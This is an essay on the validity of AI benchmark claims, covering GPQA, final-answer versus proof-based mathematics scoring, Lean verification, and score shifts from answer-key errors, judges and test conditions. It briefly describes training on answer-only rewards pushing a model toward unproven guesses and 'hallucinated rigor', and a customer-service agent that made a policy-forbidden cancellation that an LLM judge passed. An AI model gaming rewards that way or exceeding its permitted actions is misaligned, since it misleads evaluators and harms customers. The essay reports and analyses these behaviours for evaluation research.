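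A claim that a system matches a human expert also requires a standard of comparison. The cutoff for an Olympiad gold medal separates the best school-age contestants of one year from the rest, and was never meant to mark the level of a professional mathematician. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the evaluator chooses an unsuitable threshold.

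*Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), rejects the claim of expert-level mathematical reasoning because such reasoning also requires common sense, adaptability and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). This is not the brief's best argument, because someone could reasonably define mathematical reasoning without common sense, and the original paper makes the point about human reasoning in general, which is a broader construct. The claim fails even on a narrower definition, since Olympiad problems don't test parts of an expert's work such as forming new concepts.

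### Three claims from a science benchmark

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as a detailed example. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% not counting clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour spent on each question. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%.

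Salaudeen and colleagues rate the evidence for three claims someone might make when an AI system scores well. They rate the evidence "reasonable" if it addresses the obvious risks, "caution" if it has notable gaps, and "insufficient" if it does not support the claim.

| Claim | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution |
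| The system can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| The system has general reasoning ability | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Caution |

The claim about multiple-choice questions is well supported because it goes little beyond what the test measures. Experts wrote the questions, and experts score higher on them than other people do, which suggests that answering them takes specialised knowledge. The claim is rated "reasonable" for construct validity only because it isn't about a construct.

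The rating for external validity is more generous. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that GPQA scores had not yet been compared with scores on other multiple-choice science tests. In their policy brief, however, they say the benchmark has been shown to generalise to other graduate-level assessments. The paper's more cautious account fits the evidence better.

Dropping the words "multiple-choice" and "the three sciences" makes the claim much broader. GPQA has no questions in medicine or engineering, and a system may pick out a correct option that it could not have produced. To support the broader claim, researchers could compare GPQA scores with results on graduate exams and add open-ended questions from other fields.

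Supporting the claim about general reasoning requires a way to tell reasoning from knowledge. GPQA's design helps a little, because people with web access should have scored higher than 34% if the questions only required looking up facts. But a model trained on an enormous amount of text may know things that these people could not find in half an hour of searching. Salaudeen and colleagues would want to see whether GPQA scores agree with scores on dedicated reasoning tests, such as the logic questions in the American law-school admission test, and whether systems with high scores also do well on logical puzzles and philosophical arguments.

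They also consider someone who claims that a system can diagnose patients accurately because it has a high GPQA score. Accuracy on GPQA and accuracy in diagnosis may not reflect the same construct. GPQA might measure scientific reasoning, while diagnosis relies on medical reasoning, so the argument needs evidence about how the two kinds of reasoning are related as well as about each test. Giving the system cases to diagnose would be much more informative.

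### How subjective are the ratings?

Salaudeen and colleagues concede that their ratings are subjective. They gave a rating of "reasonable" when they judged that the strengths of the evidence outweighed its weaknesses. They used only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, so later studies could change the ratings. They see validation as a continuing process that no checklist can complete, and they think the same evidence may be good enough for one decision but not for another. For example, a claim about reasoning in puzzle games needs less support than a claim about reasoning in medical triage, where a mistake could kill someone.

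They recommend that the people involved agree in advance on how much risk they will accept. Developers, experts in the field and outside auditors should then review the claim together and publish their decision and reasons. This would make disagreements easier to see but would not resolve all of them. A stricter reviewer could give the multiple-choice claim a "caution" based on the same facts about external validity. Having several people rate the same claims independently would show how much the ratings depend on the rater.

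The order of the three claims is more secure than any single rating, because each broader claim covers something that GPQA did not test. Some of the reasons behind the ratings can also be checked, such as whether a study has compared GPQA scores with scores on reasoning tests. The consequential ratings, however, can reflect dangers that don't affect whether a claim is true. For example, the multiple-choice claim gets a consequential rating of "caution" because people might mistake high scores for true scientific expertise.

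### The names that developers give to scores

Readers often get the broad claim without any argument for it, from the name of a row in a table. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a 2024 results table from the AI developer Anthropic that presents GPQA as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". The same table lists SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix problems in real software projects, under "agentic coding", and τ-bench under "agentic tool use". ("Agentic" here means that the system carries out a task over several steps.)

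The label for GPQA goes further beyond what the test covers than the label for SWE-bench, which at least names the kind of work tested. "Graduate-level" fairly describes the GPQA questions, but the label applies it to the reasoning of the system that answers them. A question can be graduate-level because few people know the relevant facts, even if the reasoning is simple for anyone who does.

Salaudeen and colleagues also question OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. This claim is more modest than one about graduate-level reasoning, because it only compares the model's exam scores with people's. It becomes a problem when readers assume that equal scores mean equal ability outside the exam.

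The same choice of names applies to mathematics benchmarks. The AIME could be labelled "competition mathematics", which describes its questions, or "mathematical reasoning", a construct that readers would have to assume the questions measure.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Regulators also draw conclusions from benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 mentions benchmarks among the means of identifying such models. In the version adopted in 2024, the article names no particular benchmark and sets no pass mark. It also presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", the basis for this classification, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of its benchmark scores. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore overstate the role of benchmarks when they describe the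 Act as already using benchmark performance to classify risk levels.

An official who uses a benchmark to judge systemic risk is inferring a construct, since nobody can measure that risk directly. The official needs evidence that the benchmark measures the relevant capabilities and that those capabilities create the risk. A benchmark that leaves out a dangerous ability may give false reassurance through an unsafe model's low score, while one that measures something unrelated to the danger may lead to unnecessary restrictions on a safe model that scores high. The threshold for training has a similar problem, because the number of arithmetic operations is only indirect evidence of what a model can do, even though developers can count operations far more precisely than they can measure reasoning.

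Salaudeen and colleagues propose that American policymakers require developers to justify their evaluations before deploying a system for critical uses such as healthcare. Developers would have to state which claims about the system's capabilities the evaluations are meant to support, and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims.

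## Does a correct final answer measure the same thing as a correct proof?

Mathematicians accept a result when someone has proved it, but most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. Models often reach correct answers without a sound argument, which weakens answer scores as evidence that they can write proofs.

### Right answers without proofs

One contest-style problem asks for every strictly increasing function *g* that takes every real value and satisfies *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. OpenAI's o3 first tried straight lines, *g*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*. Substitution gives *a*² = *a* + 20, so *a* is 5 or −4, and only 5 makes the function increase. The constant *b* has to be 0. The model then gave *g*(*x*) = 5*x* as the only solution, which is correct, but it had ruled out only other straight lines. The hard part is ruling out all other functions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*,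 which reports this case, notes that the solution would earn few points or none at an Olympiad.

Models also guess from small cases. On a problem about polynomials, one model worked through degrees 2 and 4 and presented the results as the answer without a proof. The guess was wrong because the model allowed any constant term in the degree-4 polynomials, when only 6 works. Mathematicians distrust such patterns because they can fail at the next case. For example, if straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, then two, three, four and five points divide the circle into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32.

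Other problems state the conclusion in the question, so there is no answer to guess. Suppose 101 numbered stones lie in a circle, each red, white or blue, with no two neighbours the same colour. Stone 101 is the only blue one, the other odd-numbered stones are white and the even-numbered ones are red. A move repaints one stone, and neighbours must still differ. The task is to prove that no series of moves can end with every white stone red, every red stone white and stone 101 the only blue one.

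The proof uses the number of places, going round the circle in order, where white comes straight after blue, minus the number where blue comes straight after white. No move changes this difference, which is 1 at the start and would have to be −1 at the end. Graders considered the problem easy, but none of the models they tested in 2025 found any useful quantity of this kind.

Benchmark makers can convert some proof problems into problems that ask only for a final answer. One American contest problem asks for a proof that a certain angle is 45°, and the converted version asks for a third of the angle. But a model could pick one triangle, calculate the angle using coordinates and answer 15 without proving anything about other triangles.

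### The same models on answers and proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* introduced Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench in November 2025. The benchmark tests models on both final answers and proofs. Its answer section has 400 problems from past contests, which experts altered to make memorised answers less useful. A language model checks each final answer against the reference answer.

The proof section has 60 problems, half "basic" and half "advanced". Human experts grade each proof from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The guidelines suggest 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for anything less, but graders may give any whole number. Marks at real Olympiads also tend to fall near the ends of the scale.

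The table lists the 13 models tested on both sections, ordered by answer score. Proof scores are percentages of the available points.

| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs | Rank on advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% | 6 |
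| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% | 4 |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.8% | 33.3% | 5.2% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.8% | 19.5% | 7.1% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37.0% | 18.6% | 4.3% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 27.1% | 4.8% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.3% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 13 |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 score less than five points apart on final answers, but GPT-5 scores about five times as high as DeepSeek R1 on advanced proofs. Grok 4 ranks second on final answers and fifth on advanced proofs.

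Even so, the two rankings broadly agree. Their Spearman's rank correlation, which can range from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), is about 0.83. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 62, so the correlation is 1 − 372/2,184.

Rank correlation ignores levels, so it can be high even when answer scores and proof scores differ greatly. If every model's proof score were a tenth of its answer score, the correlation would be 1. Much of the 0.83 comes from comparing models of very different strength, since the same model is first on both lists and the same model is last on both. Among the seven models that scored between 60% and 75% on answers, the correlation is only 0.32. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but an answer score seems to separate strong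 models from weak ones much better than it separates close competitors.

Difficulty labels suggest that the drop in scores from answers to advanced proofs isn't simply due to harder problems. The makers rate 29% of the answer problems as equivalent to the hardest IMO problems. The advanced proofs form five complete IMO-style contests, in which a third of the problems would normally be that hard. The basic proofs are easier than the answer problems, since none is at the hardest level, yet ten of the 13 models scored lower on them. For example, o4-mini scored 67.9% on the answer problems and 37.6% on the basic proofs.

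Familiarity with the problems may explain part of the drop. All the answer problems come from past contests, while 18 of the 30 advanced proof problems are new. o3 earned 52.4% of the points on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), but 15.1% on the new ones.

The two Deep Think systems did better on basic proofs than on final answers, so systems do not always score lower on proofs. However, Google DeepMind used IMO-Bench while developing the top-scoring system, which may have given it an advantage over its competitors. Even that system lost a third of the points on advanced proofs.

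### Checking the reasoning behind correct answers

IMO-Bench uses different problems for answers and proofs. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them more directly by checking both the answer and the reasoning in the same solutions. The solutions covered 146 problems and came from two openly available models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience judged the reasoning, and different people reviewed each judgement in three rounds.

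| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training set | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80% of the answers right, but only half of the correct ones were supported by sound reasoning. None of the 13 correct answers to the IMO problems were.

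The study counts a solution as sound only if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, so one faulty inequality makes a solution unsound just as a pure guess does. The unsound solutions were therefore not necessarily guesses, and the models may have known more than they wrote down. But a reader who accepted these solutions as proofs after checking only the final answer would have accepted a flawed proof about half the time.

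In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 proof problems from school and university mathematics and sorted the models' errors into ten types. One is over-generalisation, such as checking a claim for *n* = 1, 3 and 5 and declaring it true for every positive whole number. Another is circular reasoning, which assumes the conclusion somewhere in the argument. A third is the hidden assumption, such as differentiating a function that the problem describes only as continuous.

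The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the statements, and o4-mini proved 21%. School problems weren't always easier than university ones. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 73% of the undergraduate problems but only 52% of the junior high school ones.

A language model graded the proofs in this study. When it disagreed with human graders, it was usually stricter. It might reject a proof for citing an unfamiliar theorem, even if the proof used the theorem correctly. Human graders also have to decide how much a proof may take for granted. A correct proof is therefore a less clear-cut criterion than a correct number, although it covers more of mathematical reasoning.

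### How training on final answers can widen the gap

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that get rewarded more likely. Because final answers are easy to check, the reward often depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

Suppose a model can approach a certain kind of problem in two ways. Writing a full derivation succeeds 30% of the time. Working out a few small cases and extending the pattern gives the right answer 50% of the time but never proves it. If the model starts with derivations and is trained with rewards for correct final answers, it will shift towards extending patterns. Its answer score will rise from 30% to 50%, while its share of complete proofs will fall from 30% to zero. Anyone who saw only the answer score would conclude that the model's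 reasoning had improved.

Developers train new models on solutions written by older ones, and if they keep every solution with the right answer, the new models can learn from flawed arguments too. Guo, Yang and colleagues found flawed reasoning in solutions associated with OpenMathReasoning. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, warns that a reward based only on right and wrong could encourage "hallucinated rigor", meaning proofs that look like careful arguments but lack the logic.

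It is uncertain how much of the observed gap comes from training. Both models in *Right Is Not Enough* had learned from answer-based rewards, but the study did not compare them with similar models trained another way. The flaws might have appeared anyway, because proofs are harder to write than answers.

Rewarding proofs seems to help. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave NVIDIA's Nemotron model further reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems, rewarding it for the quality of its proofs. When the model repeatedly wrote, checked and revised its proofs, its total on 30 test problems rose from 162 to 180 points out of 210, as scored by three other language models. The starting model had received no comparable extra training on answers, so the result cannot show whether rewarding proofs works better than rewarding answers.

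### How far the gap closed in 2026

According to *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded several leading models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. No model scored above 30% and most scored below 5%, although the best models already matched top human contestants on final-answer contests.

A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and 92.3% on a collection of final-answer contests, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena. The results suggest that requiring a proof no longer lowers the strongest models' scores much on contest problems. They do not show that GPT-5.5 is better at proofs than at final answers, since the final-answer collection includes problems chosen because leading models of 2025 had failed them.

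Other models still had a wide gap between their final-answer and proof scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on final answers and 47.0% on the USAMO proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.8% and 74.4%. The two models differ by less than eight points on answers but by 27 points on proofs. Across the seven models with both scores, the rank correlation between them is 0.86, close to the figure for IMO-Bench. A panel of models graded the proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. Dekoninck and colleagues caution that such small sets of problems can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models.

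The highest expert-graded score on IMO-Bench's advanced proofs also rose, from 65.7% to 91.9% by March 2026, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The top system was Aletheia, from Google DeepMind, which writes, checks and revises proofs. General-purpose models were then far behind, with GPT-5.2 Thinking at 35.7% on Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a way of organising ordinary, publicly available models that came second only to Aletheia in expert grading. Part of the gap therefore closed because systems did more work to find and check proofs.

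At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave the Nemotron system 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, after writing up to 384 proofs per problem in the first round alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better, solving all six problems in tests that the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes. Those tests gave 7 points for a complete proof and 0 if any essential step was unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Less capable models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 attempts.

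Some of the newest models also indicate when an answer is a guess. On MathArena's research-level questions from August 2026, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers and presented all of them as guesses. This makes the model's answers safer to use, but a score based only on final answers doesn't reflect it.

### Formal proof as a third criterion

An evaluator can also ask for a proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A program checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, assuming that the checker has no bug and the proof adds no assumptions of its own. No human grader can offer as strong a guarantee. MathArena also runs a tool called Comparator to check that a model has not changed the meaning of the statement it was supposed to prove.

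Scores are much lower under this criterion. The table shows MathArena's September 2026 results on two sets of questions from recent research papers, one requiring final answers and the other Lean proofs.

| Model | Final answers | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 17.0% |

The order of the top three models is reversed. The Lean set has only 53 problems, so Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is only about six problems. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may do better because it is better at coding. If they are right, the score depends on skill with Lean as well as on mathematical reasoning. The differences due to Lean skill are construct-irrelevant variance if the score is meant to measure reasoning, but they are relevant if it is meant to measure the ability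 to produce verified proofs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tried to reduce this effect by using a formal language simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a checker that overlooks small slips in notation and finds the first serious error. Models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in carrying it out. They also wrote steps that they correctly rejected when shown those steps in isolation. o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on the final answers of the 2025 AIME, usually ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models. But the benchmark's problems test pure logic with almost no mathematical content, so they differ from the AIME in more than the need for a proof.

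A formal proof also fails completely if one step is missing. *ProofGap* (2026) compared filling a single gap in a Lean proof with proving the whole theorem. Kimi K3 filled 70.7% of the gaps on its first attempt but proved only 7.1% of the corresponding theorems. These figures can both be true because a model that completes each step with a probability of 70.7%, independently of the others, will complete eight steps in a row only about 6% of the time. The whole-theorem score therefore leaves out a good deal of partial success, some of which a human grader might have given credit for.

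Lean checks the formal statement, but someone still has to check that it matches the original problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this may produce a statement that is easier than the original, or false. For its IMO 2026 solutions, *Magenta* (2026) added a judge that compared the original problem and informal solution with the Lean version, and counted a solution as complete only if it passed both Lean and the judge.

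Lean also does not record whether anyone can learn from a proof. It gives the same result for a short argument that explains why a theorem is true as for a computer search through thousands of cases. Human graders notice the difference. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the IMO's president as saying that graders found its system's gold-medal solutions from that year clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. MathArena's reviewers found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models, while Qwen3.5 often left out important details and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. These judgements are partly subjective and do not count towards MathArena's correctness scores.

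A checker also gives no credit for choosing a statement worth proving. In MathArena's Lean test, models receive published statements that a language model has selected and translated into Lean. A reviewer then keeps only those that are feasible to prove in Lean, because models score close to zero without this selection. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until Lean covers much more of research mathematics.

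## How much can a score change while the ability it names stays the same?

A model's score can rise by tens of percentage points when somebody corrects the answer key or allows the model more time, even though it has not become better at mathematics. Such score changes come from four parts of a benchmark: the answer key, the grader, the test conditions and the wording of the questions. Some changes to these parts repair the criterion by removing errors that kept the test from measuring what its makers intended, so people should stop using the old score. Others replace the criterion, in which case the old and new scores may both be correct, but they measure different things.

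### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its benchmark *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It planned a thorough human review before changing any scores. On 12 June, it released a second version, with 42% of the problems corrected or removed. Tier 4, the hardest tier, consists of research-level problems.

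| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

A model can lose points for a correct answer if the benchmark contains an error. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of a public FrontierMath problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as worded, according to the list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The answer key presumably held the answer to the problem the author had meant to write.

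Errors like this put a ceiling on the score. Tier 4 originally had 19 flawed problems out of 50. If none of the 19 gave credit for a correct solution, a perfect solver would have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%. (The ceiling is only approximate, because a model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the problem's author.)

Scores on Tier 4 rose sharply after the audit. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that collects published results, lists 39.6% in April 2026 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that uses more computation. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported 72.5% for ordinary GPT-5.5 on the corrected problems. Even a perfect solver could hardly have scored that high on the old version, where the ceiling was 62%.

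The corrections could account for the whole rise only if the model solved nearly all of the corrected problems. Evaluators normally test models on the private problems, of which Tier 4 had 48 before the audit and 41 afterward. A score of 39.6% on 48 problems is 19 correct answers. If all the flawed problems were private and none of them earned the model a point, it solved 19 of the 29 sound problems, or 66%. A score of 72.5% on 41 problems is about 30 correct answers, so the model would have needed the same 19 plus 11 of the 12 corrected problems.

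Solving 11 of 12 would be much better than 66%, but it is possible. An AI-assisted review probably finds more errors in problems that AI models can solve, since a model's confident disagreement with the answer key is a reason to check it. The corrected problems may therefore have been easier for AI models than the rest. On these assumptions, the audit could explain nearly all of the rise, but two scores from different versions of the model cannot confirm it. Ordinary GPT-5.5 also probably scored lower than the Pro version in April, which would make the rise to be explained larger.

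The audit made much less difference to a weaker model. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, in a run that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes. A correction to the grader in January 2026 raised its total to seven, or 15%. When Epoch AI ran it on the new version in June, it solved eight of 41, or 19.5%. Removing seven problems it had failed would alone have raised its score to 17%. The wrong answer keys had lowered GPT-5 Pro's score only a little because it could not solve most of these problems anyway.

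This explains how the scores could change so much while the order of the models hardly changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings on the new version, with higher scores for all models. If a test gives no credit on 38% of its problems, and those problems are otherwise like the rest, every model's score falls to 62% of what it should be, so the order stays the same but the gaps shrink. GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5 Pro by 25 points before the audit, and ordinary GPT-5.5 led GPT-5 Pro by 53 points afterwards. Someone using the old scores would have chosen the better model correctly but badly underestimated how much research-level mathematics the best model could do.

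Later results also suggest that the corrections were accurate. LLM Reference lists Epoch AI's Tier 4 scores as 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in September. If the answer key still had an error, a model could score 100% only by giving the same wrong answer. The model could have made the same mistake as the AI systems used in the review, but this is unlikely to have happened often.

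### Errors by the grader

Even when the answer key is correct, a person or program has to decide whether an answer matches it. When answers are complicated formulas, evaluators often give this job to a language model, called a judge. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems.

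To clean the data, a mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that did not suit the scoring method. Some of these asked for a proof, though the judge would see only a short reference answer such as "Proven". Others depended on a missing picture. One asked for the perimeter of "the figure shown", with no figure, and GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram. GPT-5 correctly pointed out the missing information in 28 such problems, but one judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

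The researchers called the new dataset Omni-MATH-2. On the remaining 4,181 problems, they had two judges mark the same answers from five models. One judge was Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained to mark answers, and the other was GPT-5 mini, a newer general-purpose model. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the switch raised one model's score by 12 percentage points and lowered another's by almost four. Because the answers were the same, these changes don't reflect a difference in what the models could do.

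To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. The problem or its reference answer was faulty in 14 of these cases, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. The judges disagreed on only about 8% of GPT-5's answers, so if the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong.

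Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes came from misjudging whether two expressions were equal. In one problem, the reference answer was the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. GPT-5 simplified this to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 3, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the formula also gives 3 × 4/3 = 4. Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it looked different from the reference. Recognising that the two are equal takes some mathematics, so harder problems are also harder to mark.

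GPT-5's total score was almost the same under both judges, even though they disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have accepted wrong answers about as often as it rejected correct ones. A score can stay the same after a change of grader and still rest on hundreds of mistakes. (It also suggests that GPT-5 mini did not favour a model from its own developer, at least not enough to raise its total.)

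A better judge can still grade an answer less accurately than a worse one when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, all with numbers no greater than 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers all the solutions. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference answer, while Omni-Judge accepted it for the wrong reasons.

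### When graders look at different evidence

On Omni-MATH-2, both judges were supposed to apply the same rule, and one applied it better. Sometimes graders disagree because they are looking for different things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark. It tests AI agents that talk to simulated customers and make changes in a database, such as cancelling a flight, and scores them by comparing the final database with the correct one. Companies that run such agents for real customers have no correct database to compare with, so they often ask a language model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded.

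Im applied both methods to 2,160 conversations about airline and retail requests. When the language model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time, and two fair coin tosses would match 50% of the time. The model's consistency alone is no evidence that it was measuring the same thing as the benchmark.

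In one case, an airline's policy did not allow a customer to cancel a reservation, but the agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely. The benchmark failed the agent because the database ended up wrong, but the judge passed it. Two people labelled 120 conversations independently of the automatic scores and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what information it had. A stronger model used as the judge still passed six. When Im also gave the stronger model the airline's or shop's policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

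A much simpler program, which used no language model, caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. But the program needed part of the correct answer as input, namely whether a change was expected. It also could not distinguish the right change from a wrong one, so an agent that cancelled the wrong flight would pass as long as the customer was entitled to cancel some flight.

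"Success" here covers at least two things, a smooth conversation and a correct outcome. Switching graders therefore changes the criterion, even if the results table keeps the same heading.

### Tools, time and technical failures

Test conditions also change what a score measures. The results OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 include several pairs of scores for the same model on the same test under different conditions.

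| Test | Change in conditions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | Model may run Python code | 70.6% | 83.4% |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | Model may use tools | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| ExploitGym (attacks on software) | Time limit raised from two to six hours | 24.9% | 33.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Four copies of the model work together | 88.8% | 91.9% |

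How much a tool helps depends on the task and the model. Running code raised the BenchCAD score by almost 13 points, while tools added less than two points on MMMU Pro. The lowest BenchCAD score in the table rose from 27.3% to 51.8% with Python, about twice the gain of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between the strongest and weakest models narrowed.

Whether a model should be tested with tools depends on what the score will be used for. A calculator would defeat the purpose of an arithmetic test for children, but an engineer who always works with a computer has little reason to care how a model does without one. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, notes that they reflect mathematical ability with access to computational tools rather than pen-and-paper reasoning alone.

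Limits on how much a model may write can also change its score. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit on FrontierMath tenfold because models were reaching it increasingly often. A model that reaches the limit without submitting an answer gets zero for that problem, even if it was one step from the solution. With a low limit, the benchmark partly measures how few tokens a model needs to solve a problem. Epoch AI reran a selection of recent strong models after the change. Their new scores were comparable with one another, but not with those of models tested only under the old limit.

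Extra computation can help even when a model has not run out of space. The research-mathematics test First Proof (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36, while a more elaborate system built on the same model solved nine for $1,888. Either number is a fair description of how many problems the model can solve.

Less visible settings also affect scores. An Epoch AI analysis, reported by the news site The Decoder, found that popular testing programs word their instructions differently and use different values of "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the same model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the score moved by up to 11 points with a change in the scaffold, the software that gives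 a model its tools and controls how it uses them. Differences this large can easily exceed the gap between two competing models.

Some conditions have nothing to do with the model's work. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the old Tier 4, errors in the connection to Google's service prevented it from completing three of the 48 problems. Epoch AI tried each at least ten times before marking it wrong. The model scored 19%, or nine problems, and would have scored 25% if it had solved those three. For Grok 4, eight of 48 attempts ran into such errors and generally got a zero under the rules. Grok 4 scored 2%. These lost points are construct-irrelevant variance if the score is supposed to measure mathematics, and they matter only to a customer who wants to know how reliable the service is.

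### Repeated attempts

Allowing several attempts can change a score more than any of these conditions. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A developer could truthfully report either 30% or 94% for the same model on the same problems.

This calculation applies to one problem at a time. A model that scores 30% on a benchmark might have a 30% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve three problems in ten and never solve the other seven. In the second case, eight attempts would still give it 30%. Real models are somewhere in between, so the score for one attempt doesn't determine the score for eight.

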